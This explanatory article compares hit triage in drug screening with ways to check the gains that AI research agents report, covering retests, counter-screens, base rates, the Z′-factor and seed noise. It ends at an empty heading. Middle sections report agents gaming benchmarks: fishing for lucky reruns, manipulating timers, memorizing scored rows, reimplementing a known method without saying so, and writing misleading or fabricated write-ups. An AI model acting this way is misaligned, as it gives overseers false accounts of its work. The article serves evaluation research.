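# Validating results from AI research agents: lessons from hit triage in high-throughput drug screening

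## Screening hits and the gains that AI research agents report

In high-throughput screening (HTS), a method used early in drug discovery, robots test a large collection of chemical compounds, often hundreds of thousands, for an effect on a biological target such as a protein. Screeners call a compound a hit if its first score passes a set threshold. Many hits, often most, are false, so drug researchers have settled on a sequence of checks, called hit triage, to decide which ones to pursue.

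AI research agents have begun to produce lists of results with a similar problem. These agents are AI systems, usually large language models that can write and run code, that propose machine-learning experiments, run them and report the outcomes with little human help. In a few days, an agent may try several hundred changes to a program and report the twenty that improved the score. Some of those gains will be real, but others may come from a lucky run, a bug, or test data that leaked into training. Anyone who picks the best of several hundred scores will pick up such errors along with the real gains. The question is which of the screeners' checks carry over to research agents, and why.

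### From compound library to confirmed hit

A drug project usually starts with a target, most often a protein whose activity researchers hope to change. *Principles of early drug discovery* (Hughes, Rees and colleagues, 2011) estimates that going from first idea to launch takes 12 to 15 years and costs more than $1 billion. Screening comes early in that process, so an undetected false hit can lead chemists to waste a good deal of later work.

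The compounds come from a library, a stock that a company or institute keeps for screening. Any library is a tiny sample of what chemists could make. *Data-driven approaches used for compound library design, hit triage and bioactivity modeling* (Paricharak, Méndez-Lucio and colleagues, 2016) cites an estimate of more than 10⁶³ possible drug-like molecules. Screeners want a diverse library for a poorly understood target, but for a well-studied one they often build it around molecules that already work on related proteins, which gives more hits from a narrower range of chemistry. The choice also affects the work after the screen, because a compound that already resembles a drug usually needs less optimization, as *The essential roles of chemistry in high-throughput screening triage* points out.

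An assay is a laboratory test that measures a compound's effect as a number. Screeners run it on plastic plates with hundreds of small wells, one compound to a well. *High-throughput screening against thioredoxin glutathione reductase identifies novel inhibitors* describes a fairly typical layout, from a search for drugs against schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms. Each plate had 384 wells. The middle columns held up to 320 test compounds, so the library of 59,360 would have filled about 186 plates. The outer four columns held 64 controls, wells whose correct result the researchers knew in advance. Sixteen were negative controls, with the solvent DMSO but no compound, so the enzyme ran at full speed. Another sixteen were positive controls, with a strong dose of the known inhibitor naphthazarin, and the remaining 32 had weaker doses of it.

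Without the controls a reading means little, because the raw signal can drift from one plate to the next. Screeners therefore rescale it. If N is the average reading of a plate's negative controls, P that of its positive controls and x the reading of one test well, then

percent inhibition = 100 × (N − x) / (N − P).

A compound that does nothing scores about 0, and one as strong as the positive control scores about 100. In the schistosomiasis screen, compounds that scored above 90 were hits, and the researchers retested every hit.

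Other teams use different thresholds. *Discovery of small molecule inhibitors that effectively disrupt IQGAP1-Cdc42 interaction* reports a screen, aimed at breast cancer, for compounds that stop the proteins IQGAP1 and Cdc42 from binding to each other. Its threshold was 30%. The positive control was wells containing IQGAP1 without Cdc42, which show what complete disruption would look like. The team tested about 78,500 compounds in the primary screen, the first pass through the library. After they dropped compounds that fluoresced by themselves (the assay measured fluorescent light) and compounds with chemical structures known to cause problems, 439 remained.

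The team then retested those 439 compounds in the same assay, at seven doses instead of the primary screen's four, and 198 responded again. These went through two counter-screens, which are tests designed to detect one known kind of false result. Here, the false results came from compounds that disturb the assay's labels and antibodies but leave the two proteins bound.

Many screeners also want an orthogonal assay, which tests the same claim with a different measuring method. *Target Engagement Assays in Early Drug Discovery* recommends one for every hit, and recommends that the second method not fix the protein to a surface if the first did. Some teams call a hit "confirmed" after the first successful retest, others only after the orthogonal assay.

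### The research-agent loop

In the research-agent loops that *Beneath the Diff* (2026) studies, a language model proposes an edit to a training program. The system runs the edited program, then keeps or reverts the edit based on the validation score, which is measured on data held out from training.

The best-known example is *autoresearch*, a small program that Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI and later head of AI at Tesla, released in March 2026. The agent edits only train.py, which contains a small language model and its training code, and may change anything in that file. It must leave the evaluation code in prepare.py alone. The human writes the agent's instructions in ordinary prose in program.md. After each edit, the agent trains the model for exactly five minutes on one graphics processor (GPU) and checks its validation bits per byte. This is roughly how many bits the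 model needs to encode each byte of text it has not seen, so lower is better. If the number improved, the agent keeps the edit and builds on it; otherwise it discards the edit and tries another. It can run about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight, and in Karpathy's words the user wakes up to "a log of experiments and (hopefully) a better model".

Karpathy also suggests running the agent with its permission checks switched off. The rule about prepare.py then rests on the agent following its instructions.

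In his own run that month, Karpathy left an agent working for two days. It ran about 700 experiments and found 20 changes that improved training, according to Kahn (2026) in *'The Karpathy Loop'*. (Two days at 12 experiments an hour would give fewer than 600, so some were probably shorter or ran side by side.) Karpathy then applied all 20 changes to a larger model, and its training time fell by 11%. The measure was "time to GPT-2", from *nanochat*, his project for training small chat models cheaply. It is the time a machine with eight H100 GPUs needs to train a model past the score of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, on a set of language tests called CORE. The record was 2.02 hours on March 4, and the newsletter *The Dawn of Autonomous ML* gives 1.80 hours with the agent's changes.

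That 11% is better evidence than the agent's own log because it comes from a larger model and a different test from the ones the agent had been working on. But it measures the combined effect of 20 changes, which could easily include several that do nothing and one or two that hurt. METR (2026), an organization that measures what AI agents can do, classifies the autoresearch speed-ups as "anecdotes about autonomous contributions".

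Some evidence suggests that agents' recipes contain unhelpful components. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents compete to train a small model in as few steps as possible, then removed components from the finished recipes one at a time. The most thorough round of removals, which also retuned some settings, improved the record by about 20 steps because some components had been harmful. A component may have helped when the agent added it and become harmful only after later edits, so this improvement does not prove that the original gains were false.

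Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, soon also said that an overnight run of 37 experiments on company data had given him a 19% improvement. Critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, in which a program searches automatically for good model designs and settings. Kahn quotes him replying that the older methods were far weaker than his system, a language model "writing arbitrary code, learning from previous experiments". That seems right, but the freedom to write any code also makes an agent's results harder to check. It gives the agent many more ways to introduce a bug or leak test data into training than a program that only adjusts a fixed set of settings.

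### How the two correspond

| In a drug screen | In agent research | In Karpathy's autoresearch |
|---|---|---|
| Compound | Code change | One edit to train.py |
| Assay | Benchmark | Validation bits per byte after five minutes of training |
| Control well | Baseline run | The program as it stood before the edit |
| Threshold | Rule for keeping a change | Any improvement in the score |
| Hit | Reported gain | One of the 20 changes |
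| Artifact | Bug or leak | For example, an edit that lets the model train on the validation text |

Screeners and machine-learning researchers have written about their false results separately, and the parallel between them is an inference. But Karpathy's plan for larger laboratories sounds a lot like a screening funnel. Agents would tune small models, he wrote, and then "you promote the most promising ideas to increasingly larger scales". A particular check should carry over if the error it catches arises in the same way in both activities, which are quite different in a few respects.

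A screener fixes the library before running the first plate, so the result in one well doesn't affect what goes into the next. An agent chooses each change after seeing how the earlier ones scored, which affects the quality of its proposals. In *Rehearse*, Ji and Ding (2026) analysed public logs of such agent loops and found that 70% of the modifications in the first two iterations helped, compared with 43% from the sixth onwards. *Beneath the Diff* reports that agents increasingly propose the same kind of change, even as they edit different lines. As that happens, the gap grows between the gains claimed inside the loop and those measured on a held-out set (data used only to check the outcome of the search).

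The baseline also moves in an agent's loop. A false gain stays in the code and the agent measures every later change on top of it, whereas a false hit in a screen spoils only one entry in a list. *Agentic-imodels* (2026), which used a loop like Karpathy's to search for models that are easy to interpret, recorded the baseline models' results in the agent's log before the search began. This fixed the starting point, much as a control well does, but screeners put fresh controls on every plate.

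Hits are also more common with AI research agents than in drug screening. The IQGAP1 screen took forward about one compound in 180. Karpathy's agent kept one change in 35, and in a separate run on the full-size nanochat code, an agent kept 29 out of 276, according to Garry's List. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about what tends to help in training, so the changes they propose ought to succeed more often than compounds chosen without such knowledge.

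### Noise hits and artifacts

False hits come in two kinds, and most checks in hit triage work on only one of them. A noise hit comes from random variation and usually disappears on retest. An artifact repeats reliably, but its score does not come from the effect the researcher is looking for.

*Identification of small molecule inhibitors of the Lin28-mediated blockage of pre-let-7g processing* gives a clear example of hits due to chance. Before the full screen, the team tested 280 compounds twice, with a threshold of 50%. Five compounds passed both times. Some others passed only once, and the team called them "likely stochastic false positives". Chance does the most damage to extreme scores, which are what make up a hit list. Paricharak and colleagues write that random errors have little effect on a screen's overall results because they push in no particular direction, but this reasoning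 applies to averages.

In machine learning, false gains usually come from seed noise. Training starts from random numbers set by a seed, and the same program with a different seed ends at a slightly different score. If an edit improves the score by less than a change of seed would, a single run cannot show whether the edit had any effect. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) presents an agent for spacecraft-control problems. The system measures seed noise before crediting any improvement, and it reruns the agent's best result on new seeds before accepting it.

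Artifacts need a different remedy. *Development of an assay pipeline* describes a search for inhibitors of the enzymes GPX1 and GPX4. Its primary assays were coupled, meaning that the reading depends on a second enzyme, glutathione reductase, which works on the product of the first. A compound that blocks glutathione reductase therefore looks like a GPX inhibitor on every retest, so the team had to test glutathione reductase separately to find such compounds. A screen tends to collect such compounds because it selects whatever gives a strong signal. Hu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *A Collection of Useful Nuisance Compounds (CONS) for Interrogation of Bioassay Integrity*, write that they "signal positively in a convincing manner".

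For a research agent, the closest counterpart is leakage, in which information from the test data reaches the system under test and inflates its score. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents (2026)* gave two coding agents the same loop on Quran recitation data, starting from an empty program stub. One agent avoided changes that would not generalize, even when this lowered its score. The other pushed its score as high as it could and memorized the rows it was scored on. Each agent behaved the same way in all of its runs. Rerunning with new seeds would not have exposed the memorization, because the memorized answers would still be correct.

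An artifact can also arise without a bug or a leak. Under a five-minute training limit, an edit that makes a model learn faster at first and then stall will score well every time, even though it would be a poor choice for a two-hour run.

*Rescue of mutant gonadotropin-releasing hormone receptor function independent of cognate receptor activity* describes a search for compounds that restore a defective hormone receptor, and it shows how much the results of a retest and a different measurement can differ. The team retested 4,809 compounds from its primary screen in triplicate with the original assay, and 1,668 passed. In an orthogonal assay, which measured a different chemical signal from the cell, 812 passed. Artifacts don't explain all of the difference, because the second assay had its own threshold and a narrower signal range and may have missed some real effects.

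The line between the two kinds depends on what a retest changes. Paricharak and colleagues show data from a McMaster University screen in which, over 1,250 plates, wells in the top two rows produced more hits than wells in the middle. A compound that scored high only because it sat in the top row would score high again in the same well, but would probably fail if the robot moved it to the middle. Similarly, an agent that reruns its best edit with the same seed will get nearly the same score, so a lucky score will look reproducible.

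## How much of a hit list is real

Screening teams usually drop a false hit without finding out why it was false, so they seldom know what their hit lists consist of. Researchers traced the hits to their causes in two large screens, against the enzymes beta-lactamase and cruzain, and found that one kind of artifact accounted for more than nine in ten hits in both.

### Two hit lists traced to their causes

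*A high-throughput screen for aggregation-based inhibition in a large compound library* (2007) reports a test of 70,563 compounds, each at seven or more concentrations, against beta-lactamase, an enzyme bacteria use to destroy penicillin and related antibiotics. The team was looking for aggregators, compounds that clump into tiny particles that disable many proteins without specific binding. Detergent disrupts the particles, so a compound that stops working when detergent is present is probably an aggregator. Of the 1,274 compounds that inhibited the enzyme, 1,204 (95%) were clearly sensitive to detergent. To check this sorting, the team bought 31 of the compounds again and retested them in slower, small-scale experiments, and the results matched for 29.

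*Comprehensive mechanistic analysis of hits from high-throughput and docking screens against beta-lactamase* (2008) covers the remaining 70. Twenty-five were beta-lactams, the chemical family that includes penicillin, and blocked the enzyme strongly. Another 12 were compounds that form chemical bonds with proteins indiscriminately. The last 33 turned out to be aggregators or gave results that did not repeat. Many drug projects want to start from a specific reversible inhibitor, a compound that fits the target enzyme in particular and can come off it again, but the researchers found none.

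Either 2% of this list was real or none of it was, depending on what the team wanted. The beta-lactams were true inhibitors, but chemists already knew the family well, so a project looking for new chemistry would have found nothing new. The same problem arises when a research agent reports a real gain from a trick that is already in the literature.

If the assay had included detergent from the start, the list would have held about 70 compounds, and the 25 beta-lactams would have made up 36% of it. This one inexpensive control would have removed most of the false hits, because most of them had the same cause.

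The screen also missed some real inhibitors. The researchers used docking, a computer method that predicts how well a molecule fits into a protein, to pick 16 compounds from the same library and test them at higher concentrations. Two were modest inhibitors. Weak compounds like these can be useful because chemists can sometimes improve them, and here a chemical variant did bind more tightly.

The cruzain screen was larger, with 197,861 compounds tested against cruzain, an enzyme of the parasite that causes Chagas disease. Detergent suppressed about 93% of the hits. Few hits came from compounds that fluoresce or react chemically with proteins, two other causes of false hits that screeners worry about. The wider cruzain project still found two new inhibitors, so a search can be worthwhile even when its hit list is this bad. Both screens used a purified enzyme, and the figures might be quite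 different for assays in living cells.

*The Ecstasy and Agony of Assay Interference Compounds* (2017), by a group of journal editors, estimates more generally that up to 80–100% of initial hits can be artifacts without appropriate controls. It also estimates that about 2% of the compounds in a typical library aggregate at relevant concentrations. According to Hu and colleagues, the usual advice is to screen at least 250,000 diverse compounds to find "a few on-target" hits. At the 2% rate, a library of that size would contain about 5,000 aggregators, or more than a thousand for each real hit.

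### The arithmetic of a hit list

The share of a hit list that is real depends on three quantities. The base rate, b, is the share of all candidates that really work. The power of the test, w, is the chance that it passes a candidate that works. The false-positive rate, α, is the chance that it passes a candidate with no effect. Out of N candidates, b × w × N are real and pass, while (1 − b) × α × N have no effect and pass anyway. So

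share of hits that are real = b × w / (b × w + (1 − b) × α).

A false-positive rate of 5% means that 5% of the candidates with no effect show up as hits, not that 5% of the hits are false, as people often assume. When nearly all candidates have no effect, these false hits can easily outnumber the real ones. If 2% of candidates have an effect and the screen detects 80% of those, only about a quarter of the hits are real.

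The formula leaves out artifacts, which pass far more often than 5% of the time. If they make up a share a of the candidates, and each passes with probability v, then

share of hits that are real = b × w / (b × w + a × v + (1 − b − a) × α).

Suppose an agent tries 700 changes to a training program, as many as Karpathy's did. Fourteen help, 35 are artifacts (such as bugs or leaks) and 651 do nothing. The test passes a change that does nothing 5% of the time, and a real gain or an artifact 80% of the time. These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for an agent. The table shows the average number of changes that would pass each round if every retest used new seeds and the same threshold.

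| | Candidates | Pass the first test | Also pass one retest | Also pass a second retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real gains | 14 | 11.2 | 9.0 | 7.2 |
| Artifacts | 35 | 28.0 | 22.4 | 17.9 |
| No effect | 651 | 32.6 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| Total | 700 | 71.8 | 33.0 | 25.2 |
| Share that is real | 2% | 16% | 27% | 28% |

The first test leaves about 72 hits, of which 16% are real. One retest cuts the list to about 33 and raises the share to 27%. Nearly all of that improvement comes from removing noise hits, because a change that does nothing has only a 5% chance of passing again. A second retest barely raises the share and loses about two more real gains. Artifacts pass as often as real gains do, so retesting can never raise the share above 14 out of 49, or 29%.

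A counter-screen has the opposite weakness, because it removes artifacts but not chance hits. Suppose one catches nine artifacts in ten and lets every real gain through. Used on the first list without a retest, it would leave about 47 hits, 24% of them real, which is slightly worse than the retest alone. Using both would leave about 13 hits, 70% of them real.

Many of the gains agents look for are small, so a single test will often lack the power to detect them. If the test passes real gains only 40% of the time but passes artifacts 80% of the time, about 8.5% of the first list is real. A retest at the same power leaves that share unchanged because it removes real gains about as fast as false ones, and only two of the 14 survive. In that case, the retest needs more runs per candidate than the first test had.

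The base rate also has a large effect. If 70 of the 700 were real gains instead of 14, and everything else in the table stayed the same, about half of the first list would be real.

Karpathy's agent kept only 20 changes, fewer than the 33 that the example produces from noise alone, so the example's 5% false-positive rate can't fit his run very well. Perhaps many of the edits made the model worse and so had little chance of passing by luck. Either way, the pass rate of 20 out of 700 isn't enough to tell how many of the 20 were real improvements.

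### Agents that overstate their gains

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested whether agents could invent something as good as a recent human method (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a language model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, neither of which was trained on the SDPO paper. Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and had to beat a strong existing baseline with a new technique.

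Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. But it also slowed training, and at similar training times the legitimate part of the method achieved only 15%. Even that part seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol had access to, so Sol's result resembles the beta-lactams in being real but not new. Fable's technique did not improve performance, although Fable claimed that it did.

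Both agents had inflated their scores by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from the lucky ones. The transcripts show that both knew this would inflate their scores. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the metrics, and Sol's left them out. A reader of either write-up would therefore assume a much lower false-positive rate than the search had. The write-ups also described in detail mechanisms that had little effect, and barely acknowledged existing work.

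Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training did better but did not fully solve the task. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reimplementing SDPO, and did not mention this. These results come from a single task, so they can't show how often agents overstate their results. They do show that the agents' own reports were unreliable even when the agents had the relevant facts.

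Fulcrum's *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports a more detailed audit. Fulcrum, which is developing a benchmark for AI research, asked agents to speed up the training of an image classifier. The classifier had to reach 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, on one A100 GPU. The best existing program took 1.98 seconds. By the end of the search, Fable's programs were 22.0% faster according to the timer that the agents used. Fulcrum then took the illegitimate changes out of Fable's best program and ran it 200 times, and the improvement was 7.6%. (The final measurement used a different timer and many more runs, so gaming may not explain the whole gap.)

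The 7.6% improvement was real and came from training on shrunken images at first and full-size images later, a known trick that nobody had used in the public record attempts on this task. The rest was a mixture of artifacts and noise. Fable moved some of the data preparation to before the clock started, and it had the program sleep for 60 seconds before each timed run so that the GPU could cool down and run faster. New seeds would not have exposed either of these. In some runs, Fable also resubmitted effectively the same program many times to try to get a faster machine.

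One of Fable's five runs had no real speedup, but in its final report the agent took credit for several components of the starting program it was given. It also measured its progress against a 12-second baseline that appears nowhere else in the transcript, when the actual starting time was about 2.17 seconds.

A baseline that is easy to beat can produce a false gain without any misconduct. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 could not improve on the best program, so Fulcrum started them from an older one. Fulcrum had lengthened the older program's training schedule so that it would reliably reach 94%. Both models then gained about 23%, mostly by shortening the schedule again.

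### Validated gains and mistaken negatives

Agents do better when they cannot influence the final test. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 runs by agents built on 18 models. The task was again to train a small language model to a fixed loss in as few steps as possible. An agent could claim a record only by running its program eight times on seeds it could not change. The average then had to pass a test strict enough that a program exactly at the target would pass by luck about once in a thousand tries. The baseline took 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. Fable 5 reached 2,726, closing 82% of the gap, and most of the other models also beat the baseline.

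These gains are much more likely to be real than entries in an agent's own log, though none of them came from a fundamentally new method. The company adopted the strict rules because agents in its earlier runs had manipulated the number of samples to pass the statistical test. It also had a separate language model check for cheating every hour, but ended these checks after hundreds of reports with no cheating found.

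Prime Intellect also saw agents discard good ideas. Weaker models gave up on a whole family of changes after one seed, or took a crash in their own code as proof that the idea was bad. Grok 4.5 lost a useful technique twice because of its own bugs. Ideas discarded this way don't appear on a hit list, just as the two inhibitors that docking later found were missing from the beta-lactamase list.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) also found that mistaken negatives were the main problem. They gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to review the results as if for a top conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike the kind it was built to handle. The agents ran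 on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model usage and a separate GPU budget.

Both reviewers rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with reasonable hypotheses, similar to the human authors' first ideas, but tested them on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets and presented the failures as findings. In the data-detection project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found none that worked, and concluded that no useful signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap". In terms of the formula, the agents ran low-power tests and treated negative results as evidence that there was nothing to find.

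The result on honesty was much better than in Epoch AI's experiment. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and the code and found no significant reward hacking, which they defined as hiding or misrepresenting experiments to support a more compelling conclusion. The agents tended to start with attractive claims and drop them when the evidence went the other way. In one run, the agent compared its method with a rival under an equal training budget, and the result overturned its main claim. Subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts) made up or misrepresented results five times, and the main agent, which had been told to double-check their work, caught all five.

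The difference may come from the task. Epoch AI's agents had a number to beat, whereas these agents had to write a paper that would pass review, and they could finish with an honest negative result. The instruction to double-check probably helped as well. Neither study is large enough to settle this. Kirgis and colleagues had five runs, and their reviewers had already answered the same questions in their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers.

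### No agreed base rate for agents

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) comes closest to measuring how often an agent's whole project succeeds. The researchers took five award-level papers from 2025, removed each paper's new method from its code and asked agents to beat the remaining baselines. An agent running on GPT-5, given three attempts at each paper, beat the baselines in one of 15 attempts. In that attempt it also beat the removed method. On average it completed only 26.5% of the sub-tasks. Recurring failures included "overconfidence in weak hypotheses", impatience and poor use of time.

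One success in 15 is 6.7%, but with so few attempts the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 32%. GPT-5 is also well behind current models. The 6.7% is a rate per project, whereas the base rate in the 700-candidate example is per change, and a project may contain hundreds of changes.

There is no agreed base rate for research agents. The available figures count different things and depend heavily on how much room for improvement the task has. A better method was known to exist for Prime Intellect's task, where the human record was already 21% below the agents' baseline. Someone who points an agent at a well-tuned production system can't be sure that a better method exists. The base rate probably also falls during a run, as it did in the logs that Ji and Ding analysed. Published success stories are little help in estimating it, because they rarely report how many attempts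 failed.

A team can estimate how much of its list is real without knowing the base rate. It can check a random sample of the agent's hits as thoroughly as possible, much as the beta-lactamase team bought 31 compounds again. If 8 of 30 hits are confirmed, the best estimate is that 27% of the list is real, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12% to 46%. The sample has to be random because the agent's largest reported gains are the most likely to be partly due to luck or an artifact.

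## Measuring the noise before the search begins

The example of 700 changes assumed that a change with no effect passes the test 5% of the time. Screeners measure this risk before they test any compound from the library. They run the assay on controls alone, see how much the readings vary, and improve the assay if the variation is too large.

### The Z′-factor

Most teams summarize this trial in one number, the Z′-factor ("Z-prime"), which compares the noise in the controls with the distance between them:

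Z′ = 1 − 3(σp + σn) / |μp − μn|

Here μp and μn are the average readings of the positive and negative controls, and the standard deviations σp and σn measure how far single readings typically fall from those averages. If readings follow a bell curve, nearly all of them lie within three standard deviations of their average. So 3σp + 3σn is the part of the gap between the two averages that noise can cover, and Z′ is the fraction of the gap that remains.

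An assay with no noise would have a Z′ of 1. At 0 the noise bands around the two controls just touch, and below 0 they overlap. The usual cutoff is 0.5. *Facile high-throughput forward chemical genetic screening by in situ monitoring*, which describes a screen on the plant *Arabidopsis*, calls an assay above 0.5 excellent, one between 0 and 0.5 acceptable and one below 0 unacceptable. If both controls have the same standard deviation, their averages are 12 standard deviations apart at a Z′ of 0.5.

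A screen tests many compounds. Suppose a library holds 100,000, of which 100 work as well as the positive control and the rest do nothing. The team tests each compound once and sets its threshold halfway between the positive and negative controls.

| Z′ | Noise hits | Real hits | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 100 | 100% |
| 0 | 135 | 100 | 43% |
| −0.5 | 2,273 | 98 | 4% |

The assay in the last row classifies about 98% of compounds correctly, but its hit list is nearly useless. Real libraries are harder than this one because most useful compounds are weaker than the positive control. A compound with half the control's effect would fall exactly on the threshold and pass half the time, however good the Z′ is.

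The cutoff is a convention, and teams adjust it. The Assay Guidance Manual, a handbook from Eli Lilly and the US National Center for Advancing Translational Sciences, accepts 0.4 if every plate reaches it. *Considerations for designing chemical screening strategies in plant biology* warns that the standard may be too strict for tests on whole seedlings, which vary a lot. *Hit Selection Using SSMD-Based Machine Learning Performance Metrics in High-Throughput Screening Assays* (Zhang, 2026) describes a hepatitis C screen that used a related measure, the difference between the control averages divided by √(σp² + σn²). The limit was 3, which corresponds to a Z′ of only about −0.4 if both controls vary equally. Fourteen of the 97 plates failed and were excluded from the analysis.

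For a new assay, the manual calls for a three-day trial. In one layout, each plate has wells with the strongest, weakest and intermediate signals in a repeating pattern, so that drift across the plate isn't mistaken for a difference between controls. Drift of more than 20% counts as a fault.

The manual also gives an example of why it matters to rescale each plate by its own controls. With this rescaling, the apparent strength of the middle signal differed by at most 1.2-fold across three plates. When the analysts used one plate's controls for all three, the difference grew to 2-fold and the assay failed.

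### Controls for a training program

The formula works for any measurement, including a benchmark score. The natural negative control is the unchanged baseline, run again with new seeds. The positive control is a change already known to help.

Suppose the baseline scores 70 on average and the known improvement 72, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. With one run each,

Z′ = 1 − 3 × (0.5 + 0.5) / 2 = −0.5.

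Averaging reduces the noise, because the mean of n runs has a standard deviation of σ/√n. With 16 runs each, the standard deviation falls to 0.125 and Z′ rises to about 0.63. Nine runs each would give a Z′ of exactly 0.5. The manual's formula also includes the number of wells per compound, so a noisy assay can qualify if the team tests each compound in more wells and accepts a slower screen. For an agent with five-minute experiments, 16 runs per edit would cut a night's work from about 100 edits to six.

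A Z′ of −0.5 is much less of a problem for a single comparison. With one run on each side, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would detect the two-point gain in this example about 88% of the time. But when an agent makes hundreds of such comparisons, the threshold has to rise with the number of attempts.

A positive control worth 10 points would give a Z′ of 0.7 from single runs, but the same benchmark has a Z′ of −2 for a one-point gain. A team looking for small gains therefore needs a positive control with a small effect. It can make one by removing a component of the baseline that is known to help a little, then checking that the score recovers when the component is put back. If the score doesn't recover, the benchmark may be too noisy, or a bug may be stopping edits from reaching the training run.

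The team can also use the negative control to test the rule for keeping changes. They run the baseline against a copy of itself, treat the copy as a candidate, and count how often the rule would accept it. (Companies that run experiments on their websites call this an A/A test.) Autoresearch keeps any improvement, so it would keep an edit that does nothing half the time if it compared the edit with a single ordinary baseline run.

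The best score becomes harder to beat by chance as lucky scores accumulate. If no edit has any effect, the second edit has a one-in-three chance of setting a new best score, the third a one-in-four chance, and so on. Over 700 such edits, the loop would keep about six on average. Karpathy's agent kept 20, but the 14 extra edits weren't necessarily real improvements. After a large real improvement, the new best score reflects no more luck than an average run, so the next few edits that have no effect can easily beat it.

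Screeners also keep running controls throughout the screen. In Zhang's example, 32 of the 384 wells on each plate were controls, or about 8%. The same share of 700 experiments would be 58 baseline runs. An agent's conditions can drift too, particularly when runs have a fixed time limit, because a slower or busier GPU completes fewer training steps. Baseline runs spread over the whole search would reveal this drift, but ten runs at the start would not.

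### How large the noise is

An agent's benchmark score can vary between runs even when nothing about the agent changes. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran 12 setups ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems taken from real projects. The setups combined three models, two scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools) and two temperatures (a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word). The best and worst scores for the same setup differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviations were 0.7 to 1.8 points. A reported gain of two or three points based on single runs may therefore be noise.

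Runs still varied when the temperature was set to 0, which should make a model choose the same words every time. Rounding and batching on the computers that run the model still cause tiny differences, which can grow quickly. In one pair of runs, the model's output was identical for the first 93 tokens (word fragments), then differed slightly in phrasing. One run went on to search a single file and failed, while the other searched a whole directory and solved the problem.

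In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) trained coding agents and checked the results over several seeds on the same benchmark. The standard deviations ranged from 0.5 to 3.0 points, with a median of 1.2. Since noise can differ sixfold within one project, an estimate from another experiment is a poor substitute for measuring it.

The most extreme results come from Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*. They retrained a 35-billion-parameter model that operates a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. In one task, on a copy of a job site, the model had to learn to click the "Remote" filter. Across five training seeds, it did so in 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76% of test situations. An earlier draft of the paper reported 0 out of 14 for this skill and concluded that training could not teach it, a claim Sahu and Pandey withdrew. In a different task, where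 the model only had to learn to stop, the five seeds averaged 97% and varied little.

Sahu and Pandey also looked for the source of the variation by training on three separately collected batches of data with eight seeds each. The training seed accounted for at most 10% of the variance. On the hardest task, the choice of training batch accounted for 48%, and uncontrolled differences between runs accounted for much of the rest. Scoring the same trained model again gave the same result every time, whereas scoring was the only source of noise in the SWE-bench finding. The results probably differ because Sahu and Pandey scored single decisions on fixed screens, while SWE-bench scores long chains of decisions.

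A noise measurement has to vary everything that could vary between the baseline and the candidate. When Sahu and Pandey drew their training sets from a single batch instead of collecting new ones, the measured standard deviation on the hardest task fell from 0.36 to 0.18, and complete failures fell from 3 runs in 10 to none in 24.

Error bars that account only for the choice of test items have a similar weakness. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) compared several fine-tuned models by chrF++, a score for how closely generated text matches a reference. Several differences between models appeared reliable when the analysis accounted only for the choice of test items, but no chrF++ difference did when it also accounted for training seeds.

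Noise also depends on the metric. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek, and its accuracy varied more between seeds than with any change to the data or the training recipe. But the model reasoned in Greek every time over the same three seeds. One seed might be enough to test whether a change affects the reasoning language, but it is far from enough to test whether a change affects accuracy.

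Validation loss, the kind of measure autoresearch uses, is usually much steadier. *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026) trained a 5.5-million-parameter language model from five different sets of starting weights and got a loss of 2.6283 with a standard deviation of 0.0033, or about 0.13%. (The paper's main result came from the worst of the five runs.) But the gains people look for in loss are also small. *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i* (2026) describes how a programmer trained seven more models because he worried that his improvements, some as small as 0.3%, were noise. The starting weights mattered quite a lot, while randomness later in training had little effect.

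Random seeds can also change the results of large models. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with and without a new first stage of training, using three seeds for each. The effect on BLiMP, a grammar test, ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points depending on the seed, but two other tests showed gains with all three seeds.

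Few teams can afford to repeat training runs of that size. *SPICE* (2026) used one seed per configuration because of the cost. It cites a study of 134-million-parameter models in which the standard deviation of the loss across seeds was at most 0.011. Like that study, it reports losses to two decimal places.

Researchers could estimate the noise in nanochat, the project that Karpathy's agent improved, from existing models. In *Scaling Ladder — d12 (286M total parameters), seed 1*, jkminder describes 24 nanochat models, eight seeds at each of three sizes, trained to study variation between seeds. The page plots only its own model's loss and gives no spread across seeds, but anyone could calculate one from the released models. That estimate would apply to long training runs, and noise after five minutes of training could be quite different.

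### How many runs a comparison needs

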